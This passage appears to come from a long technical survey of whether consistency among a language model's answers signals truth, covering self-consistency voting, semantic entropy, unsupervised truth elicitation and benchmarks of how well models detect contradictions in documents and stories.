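Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a bolder claim in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that the architecture itself can't distinguish truth from plausible fiction. They call Transformers "coherence engines rather than truth-tracking systems". They were replying to OpenAI researchers who blamed made-up facts on benchmarks that reward guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov see a more fundamental cause, which is that a model learns relations between words and continues a pattern whether or not it corresponds to anything in the world.

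Krestnikov's results with a single false rule mostly fit this thesis, but his results with random errors show that it is incomplete. Next-token prediction alone shifted nine percentage points of probability to the correct answers, without any access to the world. A system that tracks only coherence can still favour truth when the true answers follow a pattern and the errors don't.

Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a model's own outputs contain no useful information about when it is likely to be wrong. Their evidence is a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests. This shows that a checker that has the facts can block falsehoods, but it doesn't show that the model's outputs lack useful information about its errors. Researchers can test that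 claim by asking a model the same question many times.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A chatbot normally chooses each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency voting uses this variation by asking the question several times and returning the most common answer. The reasoning is that an uncertain model will scatter its answers, so agreement suggests that the answer is right. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) named the optimistic version of this idea the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*.

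Agreement among a model's answers is like the agreement among witnesses in Lewis's argument, except that the answers all come from the same model. Comparing separate samples removes the random part of each answer, but errors the model has learned affect every sample.

Voting works for short answers that a program can count. For longer texts, SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, draws further answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. A sentence that the other answers fail to support is suspect. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in the same year, turns the amount of disagreement into a number:

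1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other, so "4.1 metres" and "it peaked at 4.1 m" count as the same answer.
3. Let p(c) be the share of answers in group c, and calculate

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

The simplest version of the entropy measure counts answers instead of weighting them by their probabilities. Suppose we ask a model ten times how high the river rose at Eastmere. If eight answers say 4.1 metres and two say 3.8, the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.50 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten say 3.8 metres, which is wrong, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

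### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors in nine open Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and fifteen sampled answers all meant the same thing as that answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that checking whether answers agree would miss.

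Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing detectors could tell these errors from correct answers. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

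That collapse was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed and then tested a detector that relies on disagreement. The drops in other detectors' scores are more informative. A detector based on the probability the model assigned to its answer fell from 0.82 to 0.63. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

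The best remedy they found was to feed the answer to a second language model, train a probe on that model's activations and combine it with the original probe, which raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87. They had noticed that different models often make consistent errors on different questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

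On harder questions, agreement among a model's answers can be a poor sign that they are correct, even for a commercial model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question in each run. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows how often the majority answer was right, both overall and when at least 80% of the answers agreed. The likelihood ratio in the last column is calculated from Ding's figures using Bayes' rule.

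| Model, on GPQA Diamond | Majority answer right | At least 80% agreement | Wrong despite that agreement | Likelihood ratio of high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% of cases | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the weakest indicator of correctness. High agreement raised the odds that its answer was right only from 48:52 to 52:48, so consistency was a poor guide to correctness, at least for this model and these questions. Agreement still had a positive rank correlation with correctness in all of Ding's comparisons, from 0.20 to 0.59. The higher values came from competition maths, where answers range from 0 to 999 and wrong answers can vary more.

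Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected the answers using prompts they wrote themselves. They may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions, this time recording the versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the mini model's, with average agreement of 89% against 82%, but both models were right 48% of the time.

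Asking a second model may help less on such questions. In an exploratory check with three Claude models, Ding found that GPT and Claude picked the same wrong option more often than chance in the two smaller model tiers. This is compatible with the 9.6% in Tan and colleagues' study, because a small overlap can still be above chance, and with only four options, wrong answers are more likely to match.

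### Reasoning makes errors coincide

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could change how their errors are distributed. A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually also differ in size and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in which reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode.

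Voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on how many there are. Suppose that three of eight answers are right. If the five wrong ones split 2, 1, 1 and 1, the right answer wins the vote by three to two. If four of the five are the same, it loses by three to four. Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from those to one problem are identical:

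C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. The index is 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

With reasoning switched on, the index rose in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from harder problems. To control for this, Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine usable comparisons.

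Overall, reasoning didn't make voting much less effective. The distribution of errors matters most on problems where fewer than half of the answers are right, and reasoning cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting captured about a quarter of the accuracy still available, with or without reasoning.

Agreement also remained a useful signal on these maths problems, with an AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model of 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. The hypothesis that consistency is almost correctness therefore holds up much better here than on Ding's science questions. Part of the difference comes from the answer format, because some correct answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky guesses, and no signal from the model's own output can distinguish these from correct answers that weren't guessed. For Gemma-3-12B, an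 open model from Google, the AUROC on GPQA Diamond was only 0.61, but Althoubi calculated that guessing alone limited it to about 0.74.

In Ding's results, by contrast, the mini model's agreement became slightly more informative when it reasoned step by step. But that improvement was statistically borderline, and prompting an ordinary model to reason differs from switching on a reasoning mode that a model was trained to use.

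Althoubi tested seven methods that give more weight to a model's more confident answers on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all, and none improved significantly on a plain majority vote. For the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning on, a high probability at the answer token even predicted error. The chain of reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model reaches that token, so the probability mainly reflects how firmly the reasoning settled it.

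### Contradictions within a model's own writing

Models also contradict themselves within a single text. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), Mündler, He and colleagues prompted models to write a second sentence for the same place in a text and checked whether it conflicted with the first. The two conflicted for 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote. This figure doesn't measure how often readers would see a contradiction, because the method provokes contradictions that don't appear in the original text. The model is also old now.

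*Lost in Stories* (2026) instead counts inconsistencies per 10,000 words in long stories written by models. It also reports that, in two Qwen3 models, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was higher in passages with a consistency error than in the whole text (1.28 against 1.14 for one model and 1.28 against 1.07 for the other). This fits the idea that contradictions come from uncertainty, as when a writer forgets a character's age and makes up a new one. A difference in averages doesn't show how many errors an entropy-based detector would catch, or how often it would raise false alarms.

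### Should a model's answers be consistent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a language model should be held to the standard of consistency we apply to people depends on its training. A model trained only to predict text has the task of matching its training data, which is full of contradictions, so requiring it to be consistent would conflict with that task. Judged by how well they matched their data, Krestnikov's models did best when they put a 50% share on the correct answers, and the one that put 59% on them did slightly worse.

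They argue that the situation changes when developers train the model further to give truthful answers. Representing the truth then becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, and these states also need to be consistent because contradictory statements can't both be true. They acknowledge that this argument has a weakness, since human feedback rewards what the raters believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth.

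Consistency also applies to degrees of belief, and for that a model needs something that corresponds to them. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways to say yes, as(p), and all the ways to say no, ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If 45% of the probability goes to affirmative replies, 15% to negative ones and the rest to evasions, the model's credence in p is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A coherent model would then have a credence of 0.25 in the negation of p.

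In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on many sets of three related questions, such as whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. A model counted as coherent on a set if it said yes to all three. Claude-instant-1.2 was both the most accurate and the most coherent, but there was no clear trend across the models. One limitation of the measure is that a model that answers yes to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

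### Forecasts that must add up

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts because they can reveal errors before the outcome is known. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and, asked separately, a 40% chance of not winning, at least one of the figures is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for tasks where people can't verify a model's answers directly.

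Betting losses can measure the size of such an error. Someone who paid 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the candidate wins, and 40 cents for one that returns a dollar if she doesn't, would spend $1.10 and get back $1. The guaranteed loss of 10 cents measures the inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues used a measure based on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

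A correlation across forecasters is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't validate any single forecast. A model that answers 50% to every question and its negation passes this check, even though its answers are uninformative. A model also passes if it gives a candidate a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing when the evidence supports a 90% chance of winning. Other checks can catch some uninformative answers. For example, a model that gives each of three candidates for the same seat a 50% chance of winning fails because the total is 150%.

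### Using consistency to find the truth

Researchers have also used consistency to extract true answers from a model without telling it which answers are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took a model's internal activations for a statement and for its negation, and trained a probe to turn each into a probability, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimised

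(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe for answering 0.5 to both. Neither term measures truth, so values of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9, and even a probe with a perfect score does not show which side is true.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues extended the objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the formula equally well, as long as they differ between the two versions of each statement. They also added random words and other irrelevant features to the prompts, and found that the probe often detected these instead of the truth.

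*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that uses logical relations between many statements to correct a model's training. Llama-2-7B wrote statements, listed what each implied or contradicted, and estimated the probability that each was true. A program then chose the most probable set of truth values that contained no contradiction, and the researchers trained the model on the result.

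Suppose the model gives one statement a probability of 0.6 and another, which contradicts it, 0.9. Both can't be true, so the best remaining option is to reject the first and accept the second, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Accepting the first and rejecting the second would have a weight of only 0.06. The procedure can reject a claim that looked likely on its own, but if the model is confidently wrong about the second statement, the procedure will reject a true claim.

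On a test of factual claims, this method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy rose to 77.5%, so about half of the gain came from consistency and the rest from training on the generated statements. Akyürek and colleagues also gave conditions under which even a simpler version without that step is guaranteed to help. One is that the model's starting answers are right often enough, which is Lewis's requirement of some initial credibility.

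The most ambitious version so far is internal coherence maximisation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model a set of claims with no labels and searched for the set of true and false labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels D was

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one problem both being labelled true, and α sets their relative weight. The conflict term is needed because labelling everything true would make every label easy to predict. The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any conflicts, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

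Training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on correct ones for two tasks, judging solutions to school maths problems and judging answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is notable because widely shared misconceptions are the kind of consistent error that training failed to filter in Krestnikov's experiments. But the Llama 3 models in these tests were trained on far more varied text than his, and some of it may have identified the misconceptions as false. On TruthfulQA, the method matched training on correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter model but did moderately worse with the 8-billion-parameter one.

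Wen and colleagues also constructed a case where the method had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects the quality of a poem with the sun. The method finds a concept that the model already uses to organise the examples, so it finds truth only if truth is the most prominent of those concepts.

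They then applied the method at commercial scale, using it to label 5,000 pairs of outputs. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. The scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic used in production, so they measure agreement with that model's standards and only indirectly whether the answers were true.

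*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods can work. It treats coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of its behaviours, and argues that maximising it favours answers with a short description in the model's own terms. This suggests that the method should fail on falsehoods that the model learned from its pretraining text and that fit with everything around them, because the most coherent set of answers may include them.

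## How well language models find contradictions

Many errors create contradictions, though an error that a writer repeats consistently does not. The second premise of the argument for trusting coherent text is that an evaluator will notice the contradictions that do occur. Current models find most contradictions in short texts when asked to look for them. They find a smaller share in long documents, and there is much less evidence that they notice contradictions while doing something else.

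### What finding a contradiction takes

To catch the mistake in account B, a reader has to pick out two statements, the 240 houses in the text and the total of 210 in the table. In an 80-page report, these would be two of several thousand statements. The reader also has to resolve references, or work out what each expression stands for. If the table's heading is "properties affected, both banks", the reader has to recognise that these are the houses in the text. Comparing the statements can also require arithmetic. If the writer had left out the total, the reader would have to add 150 and 60 to see the conflict.

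Even then, the reader must decide whether the difference is a contradiction. Both figures could be right if the table stops at midnight and the text covers the whole night, or if the table leaves out houses where the water only reached the cellar.

Selecting the statements to compare quickly becomes harder as a text grows. Comparing every pair among n sentences takes n(n − 1)/2 checks (Chen, Lyu et al., *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, 2025), which is 190 for a text of 20 sentences and 124,750 for one of 500. Some contradictions only appear when three sentences are read together, and 500 sentences contain about 20.7 million groups of three. False alarms also increase with the number of pairs. A program that wrongly reports one compatible pair in a thousand would produce about 125 false reports on the longer text, which might contain only one real contradiction.

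### Pairs, whole documents and retrieval

Much of the earlier research used sentence-pair classifiers, small models trained to label two sentences as contradictory, compatible or linked by implication. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, ran one over every ordered pair of sentences in short stories, half of which contained a plot hole. The classifier was 91% accurate on a standard set of sentence pairs, but only 53% accurate at telling flawed stories from sound ones, where guessing would give 50%. It almost never located the flaw. "Anna lay in bed" and "Anna ran across the bridge" look contradictory side by side, but they are compatible if a night passes between them.

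The usual alternative is to give a language model the whole document and ask it for contradictions. The model can use the context, but nobody controls which statements it compares. Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made small open models slightly better at the task but more likely to judge the same document differently from one run to the next. They traced many failures to reasoning that considered only some of the relevant sentences, and different ones each time.

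They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for mentioning more of the document's sentences in its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 51.1%, and agreement between repeated runs rose from 59.6% to 76.2%. The training also used a stronger model's reasoning as examples and rewarded correct verdicts, so wider coverage may not account for the whole gain.

Neither method works for a collection the size of Wikipedia. A retrieve-then-verify system takes one claim, searches for passages on the same subject, and asks a model whether any of them conflicts with it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CLAIRE, which passes its findings to a person for review. Using CLAIRE on a random sample, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia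 contradict another fact there. The true share may be higher, because a search can miss the conflicting passage. These contradictions also affected 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, and 4.0% of those in AmbigQA, a question-answering test, both of which were built from Wikipedia.

Semnani and colleagues also collected real cases in a benchmark called WikiCollide. The best fully automatic system reached an AUROC of 75.1% on it, where guessing would give 50%. Results were more encouraging when a person made the final decision. Experienced Wikipedia editors using CLAIRE found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time.

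### ContraDoc from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Sol

The longest record of progress comes from ContraDoc, which Li, Raheja and Kumar introduced in *CONTRADOC* (2023). It contains news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction of up to 2,200 tokens, 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without. GPT-4 wrote statements that contradicted a document, a program added each statement or replaced the original statement with it, and human annotators confirmed that the result contradicted itself. Li and colleagues kept only edits that barely changed the document's perplexity, so a detector can't find the contradictions just by looking for less fluent text.

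They then tested GPT-4 itself, in four ways that revealed progressively more about the contradiction.

| Task for GPT-4 | Contradictions found |
|---|---|
| Say whether the document contradicts itself | 8% |
| Say whether it does and, if so, quote the evidence | 36% |
| Name the five most suspect sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | 70% |
| Find the sentence that contradicts a given one | 77% |

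The jump from 8% to 70% is too large to be explained by the different scoring of the two tasks, even though picking five sentences at random would succeed 16% of the time. GPT-4 could often find the contradiction but was very unlikely to answer yes when asked whether there was one. Its yes answers were correct 97% of the time, which works out to about one false alarm among the 442 clean documents.

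Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave the same documents to GPT-6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with a definition of internal contradiction and two possible verdicts. It found 69% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean documents. Some of the improvement since GPT-4 therefore comes from flagging more documents overall. The average of the accuracies on contradictory and clean documents, which accounts for this, rose from 54% to 78%. The prompts differed, so the comparison is approximate.

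In the earlier calculation, unreliable texts contradict themselves three times as often as reliable ones, so a contradiction reported by a perfect detector would divide the odds that a text is reliable by 3. A report from a detector with GPT-6 Sol's error rates would divide those odds by 1.6. If that detector reported no contradiction, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.16.

A detector that raises fewer false alarms would provide better grounds for distrust. Liu and colleagues also tested decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts without generating text. Perplexity's model found only 55% of the contradictions in ContraDoc, but it raised false alarms on 5% of clean documents. Under the same assumptions, its reports would divide the odds by 2.0. It costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Sol.

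GPT-6 Sol found 93% of the contradictions that Li and colleagues had made by adding a sentence, but only 53% of those made by replacing one. An added sentence leaves the original in place, so the document states both versions. A replacement removes the original, so the new sentence conflicts only with other details that depended on the old one. For example, if someone changes the only mention of a flood's date from March to July, a reader has to notice that the snow on the roofs described elsewhere doesn't fit the new date.

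GPT-6 Sol caught 90% of contradictions involving negations or numbers and 40% of those involving attitudes or emotions. One of ContraDoc's examples of an emotional contradiction changes "worriedly" to "happily" in a description of a rescue team searching for a boy. The result is odd, but a strict reader might not call it a contradiction, so some of the 60% that the model missed may reflect disagreements about the labels.

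Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for verdicts without explanations, so their test doesn't show how well it would do with written reasoning or whether it based its correct verdicts on the right sentences. Its stated confidence was little help in finding its mistakes. Across five types of error, including factual ones, it stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of all its verdicts and in 69% of its wrong ones.

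It did worse on contradictions in step-by-step reasoning, which matters for anyone who uses a judge model to check another model's argument. It missed 63% of those in ROSCOE, a collection of annotated reasoning chains. It did fairly well on school maths but was close to chance on some other material. ROSCOE's annotators also used the same label for incoherent reasoning, so not every miss was strictly a contradiction.

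### Errors in long professional documents

ContraDoc's documents are at most a few pages long, and people need more help with long ones. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIND, a benchmark built from professional documents, most of them financial or economic. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each document. The 375 test documents have a median length of 35,000 tokens, and a quarter exceed 78,000. Creating and checking each error took two hours on average.

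The errors are numeric, non-numeric or structural. In one numeric error, a school district's enrolment table gives a total of 5,155 when the rows add up to 5,208. In one non-numeric error, a company classifies revenue it expects after more than a year as a short-term liability. In one structural error, a paragraph about part-time workers refers the reader to a table about occupations.

The models had to list every inconsistency they could find, quote the relevant passages and explain the conflict. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the list included the inserted error. On a sample of 200 answers, its judgements agreed almost perfectly with human judgements. A model could score well by listing everything remotely suspicious, but GPT-5 listed only about three items per document.

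GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61%, OpenAI's o3 53%, Claude Sonnet 4 39%, and the best open model 23%. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 88% |
| Reports on pending bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 71% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 61% |
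| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 40% |

The models did worse on longer documents, though the sources of the documents also differed in other ways. Lovering and colleagues adjusted for the source and the type of error, and still found that both leading models scored about 2.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10,000 tokens. They didn't test the same document at several lengths, so the figure is a correlation. The models hadn't run out of room for their answers, so they must have overlooked the errors they didn't report.

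Structural errors were the hardest to find. GPT-5 found 54% of them, compared with 68% of numeric errors and 70% of non-numeric ones. A model can check a wrong sum within one table, but to catch a wrong cross-reference it must connect distant parts of the document, and missing content leaves no passage to examine.

In 78 of the 375 documents, or about a fifth, none of the seven commercial models found the inserted error. Pooling the lists from several models would therefore still miss many errors. These 78 documents had a median length of 76,000 tokens, nearly three times that of the rest, and 45% of their errors were structural.

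Recall was lower on real errors than on inserted ones. Lovering and colleagues collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real mistakes, mostly in long tables. The best models found between 7% and 11% of these mistakes. The evidence for each mistake was spread over 19 passages on average, compared with about five for the inserted errors. GPT-5 did better on 25 research papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency, finding it in 12 of them. But that sample favours errors that people can notice, because the papers' authors had noticed them. The figure of 64% is therefore probably too high for mistakes in large tables.

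### What counts as an inconsistency

GPT-5 also reported many inconsistencies that the experts had not inserted. Lovering and colleagues graded these reports for 25 documents from each source. On the five main sources, an average of 52.5% were real inconsistencies already present in the original documents. On research papers in computational linguistics, the figure was above 70%.

These percentages are less solid than they look, because the experts often disagreed. Their first grades matched on 58.8% of the reports. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

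κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.31, which implies that they would have agreed on about 40% of the reports by chance. They settled the disputed cases by discussion, so the precision of 52.5% measures agreement with the verdicts they reached, and other experts might have reached different ones.

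When Lovering and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on a draft of their own paper, it flagged the claim that even the best models miss "almost half" of the inconsistencies, since a model that finds 64% misses only 36%. They classed the comment as helpful but kept the wording, which they consider fair, though a stricter editor would have changed it.

A checker that only compared percentages would raise a false alarm over their figures for research papers. They write in the abstract that 136 of GPT-5's 196 reports (69%) were legitimate. But they also give precision as 72% for one half of the papers and 70% for the other, and a combined rate can't be lower than both. The numbers fit if the abstract leaves out the 12 known errors that GPT-5 recovered. Then 148 of 208 reports were correct overall, and subtracting 12 from each gives 136 and 196. The abstract's wording supports this reading, because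 it refers to inconsistencies that the original authors had missed.

GPT-5's score on the main sources rises from 52.5% to 66.6% when the grader's "helpful" comments count as successes. How strict to be depends on the purpose. A company preparing a financial statement may want to hear about every doubtful figure, because even small inconsistencies can lead to penalties and a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. Someone deciding whether to believe a document needs to know which inconsistencies bear on its claims.

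For that second purpose, merely finding an inconsistency in a long document means little. GPT-5 found about three confirmed inconsistencies per paper in 25 research papers that the team had selected without looking for errors. None of the inconsistencies it found in research papers changed the conclusions. If nearly every careful paper contains a few, an evaluator can hardly use their presence to separate reliable papers from unreliable ones, and would have to consider how many there are and how serious.

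### Plot holes

Fiction is a purer test of consistency, because a model can't look for false statements by checking the story against the real world. To create plot holes, Sclar and colleagues divided each story into three acts and chose a fact from the first. An OpenAI model rewrote the story as if that fact were false, and the researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third. A miller who can't swim in the first act might then swim across a river in the third. Human annotators accepted about 70% of the results as real plot holes.

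The main test has 207 flawed stories and 207 sound ones, averaging 731 words. A second set has longer stories, averaging 2,703 words. The table shows the share of stories that each evaluator classified correctly, and the share for which it also located any flaw.

| | Short stories: classified | Short: also located | Longer stories: classified | Longer: also located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
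| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| English students | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on short stories. On the longer ones, it classified only 56% correctly, and when it also had to locate the flaw, it scored lower than a program that always answers "no error". The longer stories are only about a tenth as long as the median document in FIND. However, the two tests used different models and very different texts, and finding a plot hole often requires inferring what a character knows or intends.

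More reasoning didn't reliably help these models. On the short stories, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share it classified correctly from 55% to 63% but lowered its location score from 52% to 47%. On the longer stories, high effort lowered the location score from 46% to 7%. A correct "no error" answer earns full credit, so a score that low suggests that the model reported plot holes in most of the stories that had none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, improved considerably on the short stories when it reasoned at length. All of these models are now old, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

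Many of the false reports came from misreading the story. Models treated a character's bluff as contradicting his real intentions, or magic in a fairy tale as impossible. In one story, a character said he would not try any suit more than once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction when he tried on several suits. The students rarely made these mistakes and more often overlooked a detail, a weakness psychologists have studied in readers generally.

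Sclar and colleagues also ran their best detector on a set of original fairy tales and on summaries of them written by models. It flagged errors in 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the summaries. One summary didn't mention that a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, so the dragon was asleep in one sentence and chasing a prince in the next. Many of the errors flagged in the originals are probably false alarms, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

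### Contradictions without a contradictory pair

Three statements can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible, as the flat earth example showed. Another example is a report that places the mill north of the bridge, the bridge north of the church and the church north of the mill. A detector has to combine all three relations to find the contradiction.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how well models combine spatial relations in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They told a model where each point on an imaginary map lay relative to the previous one, then asked about pairs of points further apart in the sequence. GPT-4o got more than 70% of the answers wrong, although it made no mistakes when it had the coordinates of every point. The reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most about 3% in either direction. The study didn't test whether models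 find contradictions, but a model that can't combine the relations has little chance of noticing a contradiction that spans several of them.

Lin and colleagues also looked for circles in the models' own answers. They asked about every pair in a set of objects, such as which of two events came first, and arranged the objects in the order that best fitted the answers. The inconsistency score is the share of answers that go against this order:

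I = |E_rev| / (N(N − 1)/2)

N is the number of objects, and E_rev is the set of answers that go against the order. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the score comes from an approximation that can make it too high but never too low. GPT-4o scored between 1% and 14% on three sets of dates, and o4-mini scored between 4% and 15%. A detector that relied on comparisons like these would report some contradictions that came from its own mistakes and not from the text.

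### Noticing a contradiction unasked

In all of these detection tests, someone asked the model to look for contradictions. People more often ask a model to summarise a report, answer a question from it or grade it. Suppose a report on Eastmere gives the number of flooded houses as 240 on page 3 and 210 on page 40, and a user asks how many houses flooded. A good answer would mention both figures. A model that answers only "240" may have missed the conflict, or it may have noticed it and said nothing.

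In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfali and Östling, 2025), as Lovering and colleagues summarise it, researchers planted several conflicting statements in a document and asked models a question that involved them. The models frequently failed to detect the conflict, although detecting it required no specialist knowledge or complicated reasoning. Lovering and colleagues also cite several studies in which models answered questions less well when the documents they received disagreed, and suggest that this may be because models often miss such conflicts.

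ContraDoc indirectly suggests that models report fewer contradictions when nobody asks about them. GPT-4 found 70% of contradictions when told that the document contained one, but reported only 8% when asked whether the document contradicted itself. An ordinary question prompts a model even less to mention a contradiction. But GPT-4 was unusually biased towards answering no, and newer models are less so. Liu and colleagues' result for GPT-6 Sol doesn't show whether newer models also report fewer contradictions when nobody asks, because their prompt named the error to look for too.

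A judge model that grades an answer falls somewhere between these cases. Its instructions may list contradictions as one of several faults that should lower a coherence score, without requiring it to search for or quote them. FIND's 64% comes from a prompt devoted to finding inconsistencies, so a judge that only has to produce a score will probably detect fewer in documents of the same length. It also may not lower the score for those it does detect.

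Someone who needs the judge to notice contradictions could first run a separate search for them and give the judge the results. The search would produce false alarms. On FIND's main sources, nearly half of GPT-5's additional reports were not real inconsistencies. The judge or a person would therefore have to check each reported conflict against the text before counting it against the writer. Checking a conflict is easier than finding it because the report already names the passages to compare.

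## Why people believe fluent but incoherent writing

The third premise of the argument for trusting coherent text is that readers' trust depends on consistency rather than fluency. The premise fails if readers overlook a contradiction and still believe the text, or if they believe a text more because it is easy to read. Psychologists have studied both possibilities since the 1970s and have strong evidence that readers overlook contradictions. They also have good evidence that a statement seems more true when repetition makes it easier to read, but the evidence that clear print has the same effect is doubtful.

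### Contradictions that readers miss

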